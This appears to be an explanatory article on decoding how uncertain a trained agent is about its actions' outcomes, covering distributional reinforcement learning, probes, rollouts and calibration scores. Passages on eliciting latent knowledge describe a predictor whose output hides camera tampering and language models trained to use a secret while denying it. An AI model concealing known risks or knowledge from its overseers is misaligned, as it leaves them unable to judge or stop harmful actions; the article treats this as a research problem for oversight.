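# Decoding how uncertain a trained agent is about the outcomes of its actions

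## What outcome uncertainty is and why a single prediction hides it

Outcome uncertainty is uncertainty about what will follow from an action. A chess program evaluating a sacrifice, a drone choosing where to fly and a language model about to run a command on a server all act before the result is known, and each action has several possible results, some more likely than others. A trained neural network may carry an estimate of those likelihoods somewhere in its computations, but it often outputs only one number or one answer. Recovering the probabilities then means decoding them from the network's outputs, internal computations or choices.

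### Agents, outcomes and returns

An agent is a trained network that chooses actions. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, where the agent repeatedly acts, receives a numerical reward and meets a new situation. Training adjusts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward in the long run, without anyone supplying the correct action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A deterministic policy maps a situation to one action, while a stochastic policy gives every available action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes modern language models as policies too, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word.

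An outcome is a defined result of acting, such as a win or a loss, a later state of the world, or whether a written answer is right. In reinforcement learning the usual outcome of interest is the return, the sum of the rewards an agent receives from now on, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. A rollout is one continuation run to its end, and it gives one return. A second rollout from the same situation, with the same first action, may give a different one. The outcome distribution lists all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A point prediction gives only one outcome or an average, so it doesn't show the spread.

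The most common point prediction is the average return from taking action a in situation s, which textbooks write as Q(s, a). *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) describes reducing performance to one number, averaged over every source of randomness, as typical of the field.

### Two actions with the same average

Suppose an agent can take either of two actions. The safe one always yields 1. The risky one yields 10 with probability 0.2 and −1.25 otherwise, so its average is

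0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1.25) = 2 − 1 = 1.

An overseer (whoever has to approve, monitor or halt the agent) who sees only the averages sees 1 for both actions and cannot tell that one of them makes a loss four times in five. The standard deviations, 0 and 4.5, would distinguish the two actions, but the overseer cannot work them out from the averages.

Reporting the most likely outcome instead of the average doesn't help much either. Here it does show that the risky action will probably do worse than the safe one, at −1.25 against 1, but it hides the chance of winning 10. An action that yields 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 with probability 0.01 also has an average of 1, but its most likely outcome is 2, so it looks better than the safe action. Neither the average nor the most likely outcome shows the 1% chance of losing 98.

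In a more practical example from Bista, a drone that relays wireless traffic may have two possible movements with the same expected reward. One usually gives acceptable delays, while the other sometimes gives excellent throughput and sometimes exceeds the delay limit. That difference matters for a safety-critical network. An overseer with access to the whole distribution of returns could calculate its variance, or the probability that the return falls below some threshold.

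In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the distribution of the return is fundamentally important, whereas earlier work had used it for particular purposes such as risk-aware behaviour. But agents built on this idea need not be more cautious. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes that the deep Q-network, which learns average returns, and its distributional successor both aim to maximise the expected return. The successor learns better partly because a distribution provides a richer training signal than an average. A distributional agent of this kind could fully represent the difference between the safe and the risky action and still have no preference between them.

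### Where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works, as with the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more knowledge or training would remove it. An agent may be ignorant of the environment's rules or of its current state. For example, a card player who cannot see the other hands can at best hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states of a partly hidden environment.

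Chance and ignorance can produce the same outcome distribution. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether the risky action wins with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and gives each possibility even odds. Its probability of winning a single try is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, the same as for an agent certain that the probability is 0.2. The two agents differ in what they represent about the average outcome. The certain agent represents it as 1, while the ignorant agent represents it as either −0.125 or 2.125 and will learn which from experience with the game. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this distribution over averages the value distribution, and show that it narrows as data accumulate. (Bellemare and colleagues use the same term for the distribution of the return itself.) Methods that separate chance from ignorance therefore need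 evidence beyond the outcome distribution, such as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task.

Future choices are another source of outcome uncertainty. Whether a chess sacrifice wins depends on how the attacker follows it up and how the defender replies, so the probability of a win is defined only once we specify both players' policies. Luis and colleagues count the agent's own random action selection as aleatoric, along with the randomness of the environment. This is reasonable for a fixed policy, but an overseer has reason to treat the agent's choices separately, because they are the part that retraining or an instruction to stop can change. Some of the apparent randomness in the choices of other people and agents comes from the agent not knowing their policies.

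### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

"The agent's uncertainty" can mean any of four distributions. An example with invented figures helps distinguish them. Suppose the agent is a language model playing the risky action's game, which it has a 0.2 probability of winning.

The true distribution gives the actual probability of each outcome, here 0.2 for a win and 0.8 for a loss. Researchers can approximate it by running many rollouts and counting the results. They then use the resulting frequencies as the reference distribution for checking everything else.

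The agent's distribution is the one it represents internally. For example, if its training included a lucky run of games, its internal computations might encode a winning probability of 0.35. Calling this probability the agent's own means at least that the computations encode it and, on a stricter reading, that the agent's behaviour depends on it.

The agent's outputs also have a distribution, which measures how random the policy is. If we ask the agent a hundred times whether it will win, sampling a fresh answer each time, it might write "no" 97 times. The remaining 3% is not an estimate of the probability of winning, because an agent that names the likelier result will write "no" nearly every time whether it represents that probability as 0.35 or as 0.05. The frequencies of the sampled answers match the represented probabilities only if the agent answers in proportion to them, which would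 need to be shown.

The last distribution is the one a probe outputs. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a frozen network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe trained on a record of real games might give a winning probability of 0.21. This is closer to the truth than the agent's 0.35, but it is wrong as a description of the agent because it differs from the agent's own estimate. The probe learnt the odds from the record and needed only enough information from the network to recognise which game was being played.

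Comparing the probe's outputs with real results cannot reveal this mistake. Such comparisons test calibration, meaning that outcomes the probe gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, and discrimination, meaning that scores should separate the cases where the outcome happens from those where it does not. Scoring rules also evaluate stated probabilities against real results. In the invented case, the probe's 0.21 would score well, while a correct reading of the agent's 0.35 would score badly.

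### Why overseers want the agent's own distribution

An overseer often cannot measure the true distribution of outcomes, since nobody can repeatedly run a destructive command on a live server to count how often it causes serious harm. A capable agent may have information about the danger that the overseer lacks. If the agent represents a 1% chance of serious harm but reports only that the plan will probably work, it leaves out the number the overseer most needs. Knowing what the agent expected also helps diagnose failures. An agent that foresaw a harm and went ahead has a different fault from one that did not foresee it, and more training in prediction would help only with the second.

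The wider problem of getting at information that a model has but does not report is called eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with a vault that guards a diamond. A predictor receives the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. Given the video so far and the proposed actions, it computes a joint probability distribution over all the other variables, but outputs only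 the part about the coming video. The joint distribution includes the probability of tampering, but the output does not. A network can therefore output a full and correct distribution over what the camera will show without reporting how likely the diamond is to be safe.

The obvious remedy, training a second output (a "reporter") on questions that humans can answer with confidence, does not guarantee that the reporter will report what the predictor's variables represent. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the evidence misleads the person. The same ambiguity would affect a reporter trained to give probabilities, which might return the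 overseer's own estimate of the risk instead of the predictor's.

Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks do not contain tidy Bayes nets, and expect a real model to mix heuristics, separate models for separate situations and much else. They defend the simplification because a sound training method should also work in the simple case. If real models are this mixed, there may be no single joint distribution over outcomes to decode, or none with a variable for what the overseer means by "serious harm". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

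Experiments have shown that networks can hold information they do not report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts work by Mallen and Belrose in which linear probes recovered correct answers from activations when the models' outputs were wrong. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the user is female, while denying it when asked. In all settings, the best way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. Techniques that read activations also helped, but less. Because these models were trained to conceal the information, the results show that concealment is possible but not how common it is. The secrets were also plain facts, and a graded probability may be harder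 to extract.

### Three routes to the agent's distribution

The simplest method is to read an output the agent already produces, which requires no second model. Some reinforcement-learning agents output a probability for each of a range of returns, and some chess and Go networks output separate probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. A language model can output a probability in words, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that such models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that these estimates improve with scale. But the designers chose which outcome the output covers, as the vault's predictor illustrates, and a probability given in words may be whatever training rewarded the model for producing.

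Where no such output exists, researchers can train a probe. They record the activations h at some layer of the network for many situations, label each with its outcome, and fit the weights W and b in

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where g turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, explain what success would establish: the activations contain information from which the probe can predict the outcome. The network may make no use of that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. Failure is ambiguous too, because the probe may be too simple to extract what is there. A more powerful probe brings the opposite danger, that it computes the answer itself; *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes an early warning that a complex probe may infer features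 the network does not use.

The remaining method is to infer the agent's uncertainty from its choices. If an agent gives up a sure payment for a gamble, the size of that payment is evidence of the odds it assigns to winning. This method doesn't need access to activations, and it concerns probabilities that affect behaviour, which a probe can't guarantee. But choices depend on what the agent wants as well as what it expects. An agent that prefers the risky action to a certain payment of 1 may think the probability of winning is above 0.2, or may think it is exactly 0.2 and like risk.

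## Choosing the outcome, the reference distribution and the score

To check the claim that a command has a 5% chance of causing harm, an evaluator (whoever tests a decoded distribution) needs to know what counts as harm, how long to wait for it and who acts in the meantime. Each of these can change the correct probability, so the evaluator has to settle them before decoding anything.

### What the probability refers to

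An outcome that covers only safety or only task completion can make a bad agent look good. An agent can avoid breaking any safety rule by ending every episode immediately, and it can complete every task while routinely breaking the rules. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies whose internals the buyer cannot inspect, therefore counts an episode as a failure if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. The measured frequency of an outcome also depends on the rule for counting it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, which flags borderline outputs as harmful, finds a higher harm rate in the same model.

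The horizon matters just as much. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) ran ten language models as agents that repair an emulated network, one shell command at a time. They measured the network's condition by its repair distance, the fewest commands that would fully repair it. A command counts as harmful over a horizon of k commands if the distance rises above its starting value at any point in that window, and as progress if the distance falls below that value at any point. Suppose the distance is 2 before a command, still 2 after it, and then 3, 2 and 1 after the next three. The command is neither harmful nor progress at k = 1, harmful at k = 2, and both at k = 4. A probe that correctly predicts that this command does no harm over one step would be marked wrong under four-step labels.

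An outcome distribution depends on both the state and the action, because the same command can repair the network in one state and do nothing, or cause damage, in another. The evaluator must also decide whether to force the agent to take the action or use only cases where the agent chose it. A chess program normally sacrifices a piece only when it has found a good follow-up, so the sacrifices it chooses will win more often than sacrifices forced on it in ordinary positions. An overseer who wants to know what would happen if the agent took an action it did not choose needs the outcomes of forced actions.

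The remaining choice is how to model play after the first action. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on learning return distributions, defines the distribution of the return by the starting state, the first action and the policy that the agent follows afterwards. Labarta and colleagues instead value each command assuming optimal play, much as chess engines grade human moves, so the value does not depend on the agent's competence. This is sensible for judging whether a command damaged the network. But an overseer deciding whether to leave a particular agent unsupervised needs to know the outcomes under that agent's own later actions, since it may break a link that an expert could restore with one command and then fail to restore it. The weakest of the ten agents repaired the network in only 18% of its episodes.

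### Replaying one moment many times

Once the question is settled, the evaluator can estimate the answer with rollouts. They save the complete state of the environment, and for each of N rollouts they restore that state, force the action, run the chosen policy to the horizon and record the outcome. The outcome frequencies form the reference distribution. If m of the N rollouts end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is m/N.

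*BranchBench* (2026), a study of databases that agents can copy to try things out, describes a tool-using agent that estimates a distribution of outcomes itself. To assess the risk of running out of stock, the agent forks a database into 1,000 branches, simulates 30 days of orders in each and calculates how often stock runs out. Any error in the simulated customers carries over into the distribution.

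A "complete state" can include the random-number generator. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that restarts Atari games from states it has already visited, saves the generator along with the emulator's memory, the agent's recent frames, and the counters for lives and elapsed steps. A restored game therefore resumes the same stream of random numbers, and only the agent's newly sampled actions make it differ. An evaluator who used this procedure with a deterministic policy would get the same rollout 400 times and report a probability of 0 or 1. Reseeding the generator after each restore avoids this.

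Partly hidden environments are harder to handle, because restoring the saved state also restores what the agent can't see. In a card game, this includes the opponent's actual hand. Suppose the players are about to show their cards, and the agent's hand beats 30% of the hands that the opponent could hold, given everything the agent has seen. The agent's best estimate of its chance of winning is 0.3, but every rollout from the saved state ends the same way. To test the agent fairly, the evaluator should draw a new opponent's hand from the belief state before each rollout. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, treats this as the correct way to reset a simulator with hidden variables, but notes that exact sampling is often infeasible. For example, rejection sampling is exact, but it discards simulated histories that do not match the observed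 one, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the history. Rollouts that keep the saved hand instead show how this particular deal will turn out.

A language model that only writes text is easier to restart, because its state is the text so far. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning at successive points, sampled many continuations from each point and counted the final answers. Their main dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, though it covered only 100 multiple-choice questions and two small models. Labarta and colleagues judged that rollouts would take too much computation for their 31,480 turns. They instead calculated repair distances exactly, which was possible because their network was a simple star with no redundant paths.

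Checking a decoded distribution then means comparing it with the reference for the same state, action and policy. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) does this for a critic, the part of an agent that predicts returns: rollouts from the starting state give one distribution, the critic gives another, and a distance measure compares them. For outcomes that fall into categories, a common choice is the total variation distance,

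TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

For the introduction's language model, with its 0.35 against a true 0.2, the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

### Sampling error and rare events

A reference distribution is itself an estimate. If the true probability is p and the N rollouts are independent, the standard error of the estimated frequency is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

For a probability of 0.05 and 400 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.011. About 95% of such estimates will lie within two standard errors of the truth, roughly between 0.03 and 0.07. A decoded probability of 0.06 would be compatible with an estimate of 0.05, but 0.10 would not. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues found almost exactly this rate of improvement in language models, and with 200 continuations per point they still measured an average total variation distance of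 about 0.045 between separate runs. Even an exactly correct decoded distribution could therefore differ from a reference estimated from that many samples.

The standard-error formula is unreliable for rare events. If no rollout ends in harm, the estimated probability of harm and its estimated standard error are both 0, even though the action may still be unsafe. If the true probability of harm is p, the probability of seeing no harm in N rollouts is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so 300 harm-free rollouts are still compatible with a harm rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level after N harm-free rollouts is close to 3/N. Kaur gives 299 as the number of harm-free trials needed to rule out a rate of 1%, and the same formula gives about 3,000 for 0.1%.

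If a few events do occur, GS and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of rollouts. They reject the interval based on the standard error because it contains the true value too rarely when p is near 0 or 1. The upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which the probability of m or fewer events in N rollouts is 5%, or whatever error rate the evaluator accepts. At 5%, one harm in 300 rollouts gives an upper limit of 1.6%.

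*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying agents that take many steps, traces the zero-failure case of such bounds to work from 1934 and repeats the warning that very low failure rates need very many trials. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts and no harm is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so the result hardly favours either rate. It would take about 30,000 rollouts from a single state without a failure just to show that the true rate is no higher than a decoded probability of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator can make the event more frequent by also counting near misses, but the decoded probability must then include them too.

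### Labels from the world and labels from the agent

Some situations, such as next month's election, cannot be replayed and have only one outcome. The evaluator can then label each situation with its outcome and test whether the forecasts are calibrated over thousands of situations. A single label is not enough to judge a forecast, since an agent with an 80% chance of winning will sometimes lose.

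Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, labelled language models' forecasts of news events by whether each answer proved correct. Such labels can be used to check a probability against what happened, but not to determine whose probability it is, as the introduction's probe illustrated. They are also clustered, because several sampled answers to one question share its circumstances and result, so Sarfati and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

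Alternatively, the evaluator can sample the agent's own output repeatedly and use the samples as labels. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) does this with 100 samples of the next number in each series. A reading that matches these labels predicts what the agent would write, including its mistakes. It can match them perfectly even when the agent is wrong about the world, so the paper separately compares the predictions with the true next number.

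The two kinds of label can differ widely. Sarfati and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are. As it rose to about 1.6, the share of samples agreeing on a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 37% and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%. Using agreement among samples as the probability of being right would therefore have given very different probabilities for the same model at different temperatures.

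Rollouts under an agent's own policy involve both kinds of randomness, because the agent samples its actions and the environment is random. The resulting frequencies correctly describe what will happen if the agent carries on, but not what the agent expected.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome, and for the rules below a lower number is better. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) gives this definition and adds that different proper rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently.

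Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of an event in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score and the log loss are

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

With more than two possible outcomes, the log loss for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened, and the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes.

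It is easy to verify that the Brier score is proper. If an event has a true probability of 0.2, a forecast of p has an expected score of

0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p² = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.2. The average absolute error fails this test. Its expected value is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 0, so it would reward an agent for calling every unlikely harm impossible.

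Log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a harm has a true probability of 0.01 and the forecast is 0.0001. The expected Brier score rises from its best value of 0.0099 to 0.0100, which few evaluators would notice. The expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.092. If the forecast is exactly 0 and the harm occurs, the log loss is infinite.

The Brier score also splits into parts. Group together the cases that received the same forecast, and let group g have n_g cases, a forecast of p_g and an event frequency of ȳ_g, with ȳ the frequency over all cases. Then

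Brier = Σ_g (n_g/N)(p_g − ȳ_g)² − Σ_g (n_g/N)(ȳ_g − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is the reliability term. Despite its name, it measures error, and it is zero when every forecast equals the event's frequency in its group. The second sum, which is subtracted, is the resolution. It measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, so more resolution lowers the score. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is.

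### Calibration without discrimination

Evaluators often report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare each bin's average forecast p̄_b with its event frequency ȳ_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one case where the event happened and one where it did not. AUROC is the probability that the event case has the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

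AUROC = P(p_event > p_no event) + ½ P(p_event = p_no event).

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every event case ranks above every other case.

To see why both are needed, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 50 cause harm. Of the 100 risky actions, 41 cause harm, and of the other 900, 9 do. One forecaster gives every action the base rate, 0.05, as its probability of harm. Another gives the risky actions 0.41 and the rest 0.01. A third separates the two groups equally well but gives half those probabilities, 0.205 and 0.005.

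| Forecasts (risky / other) | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| 0.41 / 0.01 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.0331 |
| 0.205 / 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.0373 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 5% of the actions it rated at 5% caused harm, but an overseer cannot use it to choose which actions to stop. Its resolution is zero, so its Brier score equals the base uncertainty, 0.05 × 0.95. The halved forecasts understate every risk by half, but they have the same AUROC as the correct ones because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Their Brier score is still better than the base-rate forecaster's. The base-rate forecaster lacks what *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls sharpness, the concentration of a forecast. The paper describes good forecasts as the sharpest ones that remain calibrated.

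Two confidence readings can discriminate about equally well but differ in calibration. In one comparison by Sarfati and colleagues, a probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and an ECE of 0.044, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758 and an ECE of 0.093.

Both measures can mislead when samples are small or mixed. ECE is above zero on average even when forecasts equal the true probabilities, because observed frequencies vary by chance. In a bin of 20 cases with true probability 0.5, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency is about 0.09. AUROC can be high merely because some episodes are easier than others. Labarta and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC within single episodes, where a verifier has to rank actions from the same episode, and excluded any comparison with fewer than 25 cases in the rarer class.

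### Scoring a distribution of returns

Returns are numbers, so a decoded distribution may consist of quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the return falls below 5% of the time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an actual return y, the pinball loss is

L(τ, q, y) = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

If the forecast 5% quantile q is −10 and the return is 50, the loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3. If the return is −30, the loss is 0.95 × 20 = 19. Raising q by a small step adds 0.95 of that step to the loss when the return is below q, and subtracts 0.05 of it when the return is above q. These effects cancel on average when 5% of returns fall below q, so minimising the average loss gives the 5% quantile.

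Two quantiles make an interval. The values at 5% and 95% should enclose 90% of returns, and interval coverage is the fraction that they actually enclose:

Coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ},

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the interval and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, since an agent could give one wide interval for every action and cover exactly 90% of returns.

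The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole distribution at once. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), on evaluating forecasts of extreme events, describes it as the integral of Brier scores: for every threshold z, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the return is at most z, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of those probabilities,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The CRPS can also be used to compare a distribution with a point prediction. For the introduction's risky action, with payoffs of 10 and −1.25, the expected CRPS is 1.8 for the correct distribution and 3.6 for a point prediction of the average payoff, 1.

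### How averages hide the harmful tail

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands. For 9,900 routine commands, the decoded probability of harm is 0.021, and 198 (2%) cause harm. The other 100 commands delete data. Their decoded probability of harm is 0.001, but 10 (10%) cause harm, so the decoded probability is a hundred times too low. The expected calibration error is still only 0.002 with one bin for each decoded probability, because deletions make up just 1% of the commands. With ten equal-width bins it is zero, because every command falls in the lowest bin, where the decoded probabilities add up to 208 expected harms and 208 occur.

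A proper score is not enough by itself, because correcting all the forecasts in this example would improve the average Brier score by only about 0.5% and the log loss by under 4%. The evaluator has to score the dangerous class of actions separately, and should choose that class before seeing the outcomes, because scoring only the cases where harm occurred would favour a forecaster that always predicts harm. Coverage should likewise be checked separately at each end of the interval. A 90% interval with 5% in each tail can have exactly the right coverage while every miss falls below its lower end, so that 10% of returns are that bad instead of the 5% the forecast implies.

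Some real models are unevenly calibrated in this way. Sarfati and colleagues found that stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers stated at 0.93 confidence were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. These gaps of 0.23 and 0.31 are far larger than the overall ECE of 0.093, and they affect the answers a user would be most inclined to trust.

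### Ten forecasts scored by hand

The table below gives ten invented forecasts of harm, 0.1 for five commands and 0.6 for the other five.

| Forecast | Outcome | Cases | Squared error per case | Log loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no harm | 4 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | harm | 1 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 0.6 | no harm | 3 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 0.6 | harm | 2 | 0.16 | 0.511 |

The squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.08 + 0.32 = 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. The log losses add up to about 6.49, for an average of 0.649.

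Harm followed 20% of the forecasts of 0.1 and 40% of the forecasts of 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the reliability term is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. Overall, 3 of the 10 commands caused harm, so the base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each group's frequency is 0.1 away from 0.3, so the resolution is 0.01. Reliability minus resolution plus base uncertainty gives the Brier score, 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.225.

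The AUROC compares each harmful command with each harmless one, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The harmful command has the higher forecast in 8 pairs and the same forecast in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21 ≈ 0.62. These forecasts carry some information about which commands are dangerous, but a constant forecast of 0.3 would have had a better Brier score, 0.21. Replacing 0.1 and 0.6 with the observed frequencies, 0.2 and 0.4, would lower the score to 0.20, but the evaluator would need new cases to show that the correction works. Ten cases are too few even to show that the forecast of 0.6 was too high. If it were exactly right, the five commands with that forecast would still produce two or fewer harms 32% of the time.

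## Reading return distributions from reinforcement-learning agents

The distribution of returns that a reinforcement-learning agent outputs for each action reflects the training method as well as what the agent has learnt. Some methods widen the distribution, others narrow it, and some produce a histogram that was not meant to describe returns.

### From average returns to distributions

The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state:

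G = R + γG′.

Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R + γQ(S′, A′)],

where S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy picks there. This equation lets an agent learn without playing episodes to their end. After a single step it has a reward and its own estimate of Q(S′, A′), and it moves Q(s, a) towards R + γQ(S′, A′).

The distributional Bellman equation leaves out the averaging. Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s, so that its mean is Q(s, a). Then

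Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side has three sources of randomness: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on. To compute the new distribution, we take the return distribution of each possible next state and action, shrink it towards 0 by the factor γ, shift it by the reward, and mix the results according to their probabilities.

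Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy these updates converge to the true return distributions. They measured progress by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Each update multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance over all states and actions by at most γ. The total variation distance need not shrink. Suppose two estimates of the next return are "certainly 1" and "certainly 2". With γ = 0.5 and no reward, they become "certainly 0.5" and "certainly 1". The Wasserstein distance has halved, but the total variation distance is still 1 because the two distributions do not overlap.

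Every target contains the network's own prediction for the next state, so an error in the spread of one state's distribution carries over to the states that lead to it.

### C51: fixed returns with learnt probabilities

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so its designers have to choose the distribution's form. The method of Bellemare and colleagues fixes 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and the network outputs a probability for each. The method is called C51 after the number of possible returns.

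After each step, C51 takes the return distribution of the next action with the highest mean return. It multiplies each of the 51 returns by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely fall on the grid, so C51 projects them onto it by splitting the probability of each one between its two nearest grid points, giving more to the nearer. Training then uses the log loss to move the network's output for the original state and action towards the projected distribution.

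In one moment from the Atari game Space Invaders, three of the available actions led the agent to fire its laser too early and eventually lose. The return distributions for these actions had substantial probability at 0, separate from the probability at the higher returns that follow survival, and an average would have merged the two.

In Pong, C51's distributions had two peaks for several frames around the moment a point was scored. The exact timing of the reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot observe, and its input does not include past rewards, so it cannot tell whether the reward has already arrived. Rollouts from a saved copy of the game would not show this uncertainty about a hidden state.

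### One update by hand

For example, suppose a grid has only three returns, 0, 1 and 2. The next state's distribution has half its probability on 0 and half on 2, and the reward and discount are both 0.5.

| Next return | Probability | Reward + discounted return | Given to 0 | Given to 1 | Given to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
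| Total | 1 | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Before the projection, the return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The projected distribution still has a mean of 1, but its variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, so half of the decoded variance comes from the grid. The projection also assigns probability 0.25 to a return of 0, although the return can never be below 0.5. If a return of 0 meant failure, an overseer would wrongly see a 25% risk of failure.

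The same thing happens on any grid. Splitting the probability of a return y between neighbouring points z₁ and z₂ adds (y − z₁)(z₂ − y) to the variance, which is at most a quarter of the squared spacing. C51's spacing is 0.4, so one update adds at most 0.04. But the additions accumulate over a long episode, since each update also passes back γ² times the variance of the next state. With a discount of 0.99 they can build up to

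0.04/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.0,

which is a standard deviation of 1.4 in a game with no randomness at all. If the returns fall evenly between the grid points, the figure is about 1.2.

Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the learnt distributions were often close to Gaussian instead of being concentrated on one or two values, since the Atari emulator they used is deterministic. They suggested that the discretisation was responsible, though they also listed other sources of randomness, such as the changing policy and approximation errors. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe C51 as preserving the mean but overestimating the variance.

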